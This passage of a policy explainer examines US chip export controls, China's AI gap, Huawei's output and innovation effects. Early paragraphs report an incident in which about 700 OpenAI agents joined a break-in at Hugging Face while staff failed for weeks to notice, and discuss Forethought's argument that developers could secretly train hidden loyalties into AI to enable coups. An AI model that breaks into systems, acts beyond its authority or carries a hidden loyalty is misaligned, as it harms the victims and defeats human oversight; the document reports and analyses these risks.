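The merger would end the race inside America but might worsen the one with China, which would probably see a single government-backed project as a military programme. Amodei admits that Anthropic faces a milder form of this problem, since being ahead helps it set an example but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz is more critical, saying that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race too.

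Secrecy is the other drawback of centralisation. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, Anthropic's staff could read METR's report and discuss it in public, and Amodei told his company to act as if the incident had happened there. A single project handling state secrets might have classified both the incident and the report. Researchers would also have no second developer's models to compare with the first's to see whether a fault was unusual.

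Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, are more worried about who would run such a project. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) they argue that people who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that check. A leader could openly make the systems loyal to himself, a developer could secretly train a loyalty into them, or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself. Forethought's researchers have also tentatively opposed a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

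In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon went to another supplier, so competition makes a refusal less effective. But a merged project might have had nobody in a position to refuse. The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence, since no person was directing the agents. It does show that staff at a leading developer can fail for weeks to notice what a large group of agents is working towards, which is roughly what a hidden loyalty would need.

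A merged project could divide control internally. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would allow a risky training run only if several parties agreed to it, much as launching a nuclear weapon requires more than one person. This would protect better against a rogue executive than against a president who can replace the other people whose agreement is needed.

### Denying chips to rivals and regulating their owners

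Export controls restrict who may have chips, but they put few conditions on what an approved owner does with them, and most of those conditions concern China. BIS's November rule requires a data centre in Frankfurt to account for its Chinese customers, but it would not have required OpenAI to report that about 700 of its agents had joined a break-in.

Still, the controls can make safety rules easier to adopt. American developers can't easily escape regulation by moving abroad if most of the computing power is in the United States, and Congress has less reason to fear that a strict law will let China take the lead. Scher and Thiergart add that if export controls concentrated chips, fewer governments would have to accept inspections. They think a strong lead, with very good security around the model weights, might even let the United States manage without an international agreement for a while.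 ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion.

If an agreement needs China's participation, the controls make it harder to verify. Inspectors must first know where China's chips are, and many were smuggled in. Beijing would have to declare hardware that its companies obtained in violation of American law, and Washington would probably have to promise not to punish them for it. The controls also push China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count.

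*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes rewarding countries that accept inspections by allowing only them to import the best chips. This incentive looks weaker after 2026, when Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved. China might want Blackwell chips more, since smugglers evidently find buyers for them, but Congress is trying to make them harder to sell.

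Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland would start by pausing American research, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and would slow China down by other means only if talks failed. So far the two governments have a much smaller project, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either to count the other's chips.

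In Washington, controls on rivals are moving faster than rules for American companies. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the three chip bills to this year's defence bill. Any broad safety law will probably have to wait for the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Until then, federal law will not require a developer in California to tell anyone if its AI agents break into another company.

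## What have the controls done to innovation?

The controls have probably made Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from releasing models a few months behind the best American ones. They have also given those companies strong reasons to buy Chinese chips. In the United States, they have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales without any visible harm to its research. It is much harder to say how much of this would have happened without the controls.

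### Why the effect is hard to measure

BIS issued its first chip rules in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Spending on AI then rose sharply in both the United States and China, so comparing Chinese AI before and after the rules mostly measures the effect of that spending. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before the rules. And because Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips, few felt the full effect of the controls.

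A lack of money could also explain any Chinese weakness. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, blamed Chinese developers' shortage of computing power on both the controls and limited capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies will invest roughly $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The controls matter less to companies that couldn't afford the chips anyway. But Chinese companies would probably invest more if they could buy Nvidia's best chips, so the controls may explain part of the spending gap too.

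A 2007 rule provides a cleaner test. BIS restricted exports to China of civilian goods that could help its military, first proposing 77 product categories and then dropping 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported goods from the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and other foreign suppliers didn't make up the difference. But the affected companies' research spending rose by 49% relative to the others, and their patent applications rose by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

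This is good evidence that export controls can stimulate research in the country they target. It is weaker evidence that they help that country catch up, because patent counts don't measure how good the inventions were. BIS also chose which goods to drop partly based on whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the goods weren't split into the two groups at random. Many of the goods were ordinary industrial products, which are probably easier to replace than the machines that print the most advanced chips.

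There is less evidence on recent controls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) write in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that little is known about how the controls affect the finances of the companies they target. Economists disagree about whether Chinese companies filed more or fewer patents after being added to the Entity List.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

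The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), similarly estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by May, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own tests put it level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

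Some reports give a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, puts it at around 3%, and the defence website War on the Rocks cites 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to Heffernan, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the points have no natural zero. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be about 8%. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is useful for choosing a chatbot for everyday questions but is of little use for comparing models on hard tasks.

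Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed very differently on easy and hard tasks. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a *Bloomberg Businessweek* test in which seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

Kimi K3 did less well at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark in which models try to turn 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The leading American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3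 also got through only about half of a simulated company network that those models nearly completed. The assessment is preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on the browser benchmark alone. The two institutes also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, which matters more for a model that anyone can download.

The leading American models had moved further ahead by November. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

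### The shortage of computing power

Moonshot is especially exposed to the November rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that its major releases, now about six months apart, could take 12 months or longer if it lost all access to computing abroad. That could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carries the Reuters report.

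A simple calculation makes the delay plausible. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Kimi K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming Moonshot used as much text as another Chinese developer did. A foreign data centre can rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would need about two and a half years to complete the run, or about half that with 8-bit numbers.

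The delay at Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is harder to blame on the rule. The company planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and didn't. But the rule took effect only on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. One person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The same person said the rule could push the release into 2027.

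Chan expects defences against distillation and limits on rented chips to affect different stages of development, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The defences hurt sooner, because developers use other models' answers in post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model for particular tasks. The limits on rented chips mostly affect pretraining, the huge first stage of building each new flagship. The reported delays come from a few anonymous people, so the dates could easily be wrong.

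### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in total computing power is wider because Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's about 23 million.

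BIS's December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory seem to have hurt Huawei badly. Epoch estimates where the memory for this year's chips will come from:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory that isn't high-bandwidth | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

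Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, though, and Epoch expects the weakness of the chips themselves to start to matter more by 2028. SMIC, which makes them, can't buy the machines it needs to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but it doesn't expect an AI chip built this way until 2030.

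A company with enough weak chips can still train a large model. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the training took about 33 days. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time, so it needed far less computing than its size suggests. The model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well below the frontier.

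Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of Kimi K3's. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, because developers first run many smaller experiments. Matching one GB300 takes eight to ten Huawei chips in training, but only three to five when answering users. For now, the controls therefore limit training the most, which BIS targeted in 2022.

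### Did scarcity make Chinese AI efficient?

People who think the controls have backfired often say that the shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Whack-a-Chip*. They studied Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese internet company Tencent had just released with its training code. Tencent said in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20 chips, which companies could export to China without a licence at the time.

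Gupta and colleagues also showed how to identify a developer's chips by elimination. Tencent's code used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips don't support, and direct chip-to-chip links that Nvidia allows only on data-centre products. That left a few modern data-centre chips, and the code alone couldn't narrow the list further. The developers of two image and video models linked to Tencent had reported using A100s and H100s, which were under export control. Gupta and colleagues concluded that limits on chip performance were futile, because companies would get restricted chips anyway and make up for weaker ones with better software.

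Tencent's paper on Hunyuan-Large says that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. By BIS's measure it offers about 15%, which if anything makes Tencent's work more impressive. But Tencent compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, which were behind the best closed ones.

"Whack-a-Chip: The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls" compares the controls to a game of whack-a-mole, and the comparison has held up well. BIS blocked the H20 in 2025, the government then allowed it again, and Chinese companies trained on rented chips abroad until BIS moved against that too. The paper's claim that the controls are futile has held up less well. Two years later, Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, and Moonshot expects to slow down badly without them.

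There is some evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, relative to American research. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project in China and by 0.012 in the United States. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the controls caused either change. Chinese open models were improving quickly at the time, which would have attracted Chinese developers anyway.

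The designs of individual models are more direct evidence of the controls' effect on innovation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips whose connections to each other Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. Meituan designed its LongCat model for chips with little memory and split the training work in six ways. Both companies would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted Nvidia hardware.

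But many of the methods came from companies with plenty of chips. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large with a number format from Google and a software library from Microsoft. Efficiency saves money as well as chips, so American companies want it too. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

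Prices also suggest that scarcity gave Chinese developers a modest advantage at most. A special advantage should have made their models much cheaper than American models of similar ability. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost up to 53% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, but up to 41% more on the other two. In the coffee-shop test, Alibaba's model cost $4.08 and OpenAI's cheap model cost $4.35. Prices are only a rough guide, because companies can sell below cost.

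Some of the advantage may also come from distillation, since a developer that learns from another company's model can skip expensive work. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture. The chip shortage probably made Chinese engineers somewhat better at saving computing power, but most of the improvement would likely have happened anyway.

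### What Nvidia lost

American chip companies argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. After the H20 ban, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia has recently spent roughly a tenth of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, $4 billion in sales would fund about $400 million of research.

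But Nvidia's data-centre computing sales were still $33.8 billion that quarter, 50% more than a year earlier. The company has since committed billions of dollars to Anthropic, one of its customers, so a lack of money is probably not holding back its research.

Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. That is only partly true of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia found other buyers for about $650 million of H20s that quarter, a sixth of the drop in sales. The reply is much stronger for chips that American companies also want, because while memory is scarce, a new H200 for a Chinese customer uses parts that could go into a chip for an American one.

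CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found the recent controls had no impact on innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes what is probably the same study, which covered 30 semiconductor companies and found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But demand for AI chips was growing so fast that research budgets would have risen under almost any policy. Controls can still hurt suppliers in other ways. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found American suppliers affected by export controls lost profits, bank lending and jobs.

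The better argument for selling to China is that the controls push developers away from Nvidia's software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which makes it expensive for them to switch to another company's chips. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Each developer that switches makes Huawei's software better for the next one, and might not come back even if Washington dropped the controls. Nvidia could lose a large market this way years before its research budget fell.

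### Universities, start-ups and other countries

American universities show why it is important to separate the effects of the controls from those of ordinary scarcity. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American researchers who couldn't get H100s were making do with older A100s, and that academic laboratories used some of the same techniques as Tencent. No export rule stopped these laboratories from buying better chips; either they couldn't afford them or bigger customers had bought them first. Any effect the controls had on them was probably to leave slightly more chips for American buyers. The main legal burden on universities comes from the rules on deemed exports.

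Some American start-ups have gained from Chinese AI. Polsia, a San Francisco company that uses AI agents to run other businesses, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, El Financiero reports. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. If the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, as Jin and colleagues think possible, the controls have indirectly helped Anthropic's customers switch to Chinese models. A ban on Chinese models, which Washington has reportedly considered, would end such savings.

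In South-East Asia, the November rule has freed up existing computing power but restricted new supply. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare capacity, because data centres can no longer rent so freely to Chinese companies. A start-up in Singapore might therefore rent chips more cheaply for a while. But Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. If that lasts, local companies will fall behind as the existing chips age. The halt comes from the controls rather than a general shortage, because the same servers can still go to Japan.

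Controls on models have affected other countries more abruptly. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that foreign businesses and governments that lost Fable 5 in June had no contractual remedy. The loss lasted less than three weeks, but a start-up choosing a model to build on now has to consider that risk.

### How China has responded

Beijing's most forceful response has been to require licences for rare-earth exports, though it suspended part of this requirement in its deal with Trump. The licences give China leverage in negotiations, but it would also suffer from a complete break. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

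Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington allows, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won on quality. Shares in CXMT, China's main memory maker, rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it, according to Cunningham. American controls and Beijing's industrial policy both help CXMT, so it is hard to say which has helped more.

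Jin and colleagues describe a third response, official support for open-source AI. China had promoted open technology since at least 2015, well before the chip controls, but has since made the policy more explicit. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at an AI conference in July 2026. Open models can make China less dependent on foreign technology, and developers abroad improve them for free.

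On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through a website or app, so a Chinese company could serve foreign customers more easily from servers at home than from abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt, much as the United States exempted open weights from its control on models. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the ministry settles the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The draft suggests that the Chinese government thinks its AI companies now have technology worth protecting.

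### Where supporters and critics disagree

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company can usually gather enough chips for one important model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. Supporters can therefore argue that the controls are working even if China builds good models. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for the laboratories to recruit from the United States. Recruiting is also harder because they pay only about an eighth as much as American laboratories.

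Supporters of the controls also worry about relaxing them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculate that the new H200 policy cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Nvidia's data-centre chips have doubled in speed about every 1.43 years, so the gap shrinks from about six and a half years of progress to about two and a half. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's figures support this, since they put Huawei's whole output in 2026 at the equivalent of fewer than a million H100s. CFR also says that Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred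 times as many chips by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Huawei's output is already nearly 4% of Nvidia's.

Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from both measures, but the reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI are consistent with its argument.

Critics argue that a lead gained through export controls won't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points to stockpiling, rented chips and faster Chinese innovation, for which the 2007 rule is a precedent. Chatham House raises a diplomatic problem, that allies can't plan around a policy that keeps changing. Jin and colleagues suggest that chip controls could help create a rival set of models and tools that developers everywhere come to use.

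Several of these disagreements are factual, and some may be settled soon. Paul Triolo, the consultant who criticised the controls' widening scope, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs close to Western performance. Chan says the real benchmark will be Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. He expects the gap with the United States to widen in the near term while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, supporters of the controls are describing their near-term effect and critics their long-term one.

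They would still disagree about aims. Someone who wants American hospitals and banks to have a few more months to repair their software will accept a stronger Huawei in 2032 in exchange, while someone who wants Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology will see that as a failure. A start-up that saves $900,000 a month with a Chinese model may not want Chinese AI to slow down at all.

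Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and no one seemed to have a clear answer. Without one, officials can always treat a small gap as a reason to tighten the controls and a large gap as proof that they work.
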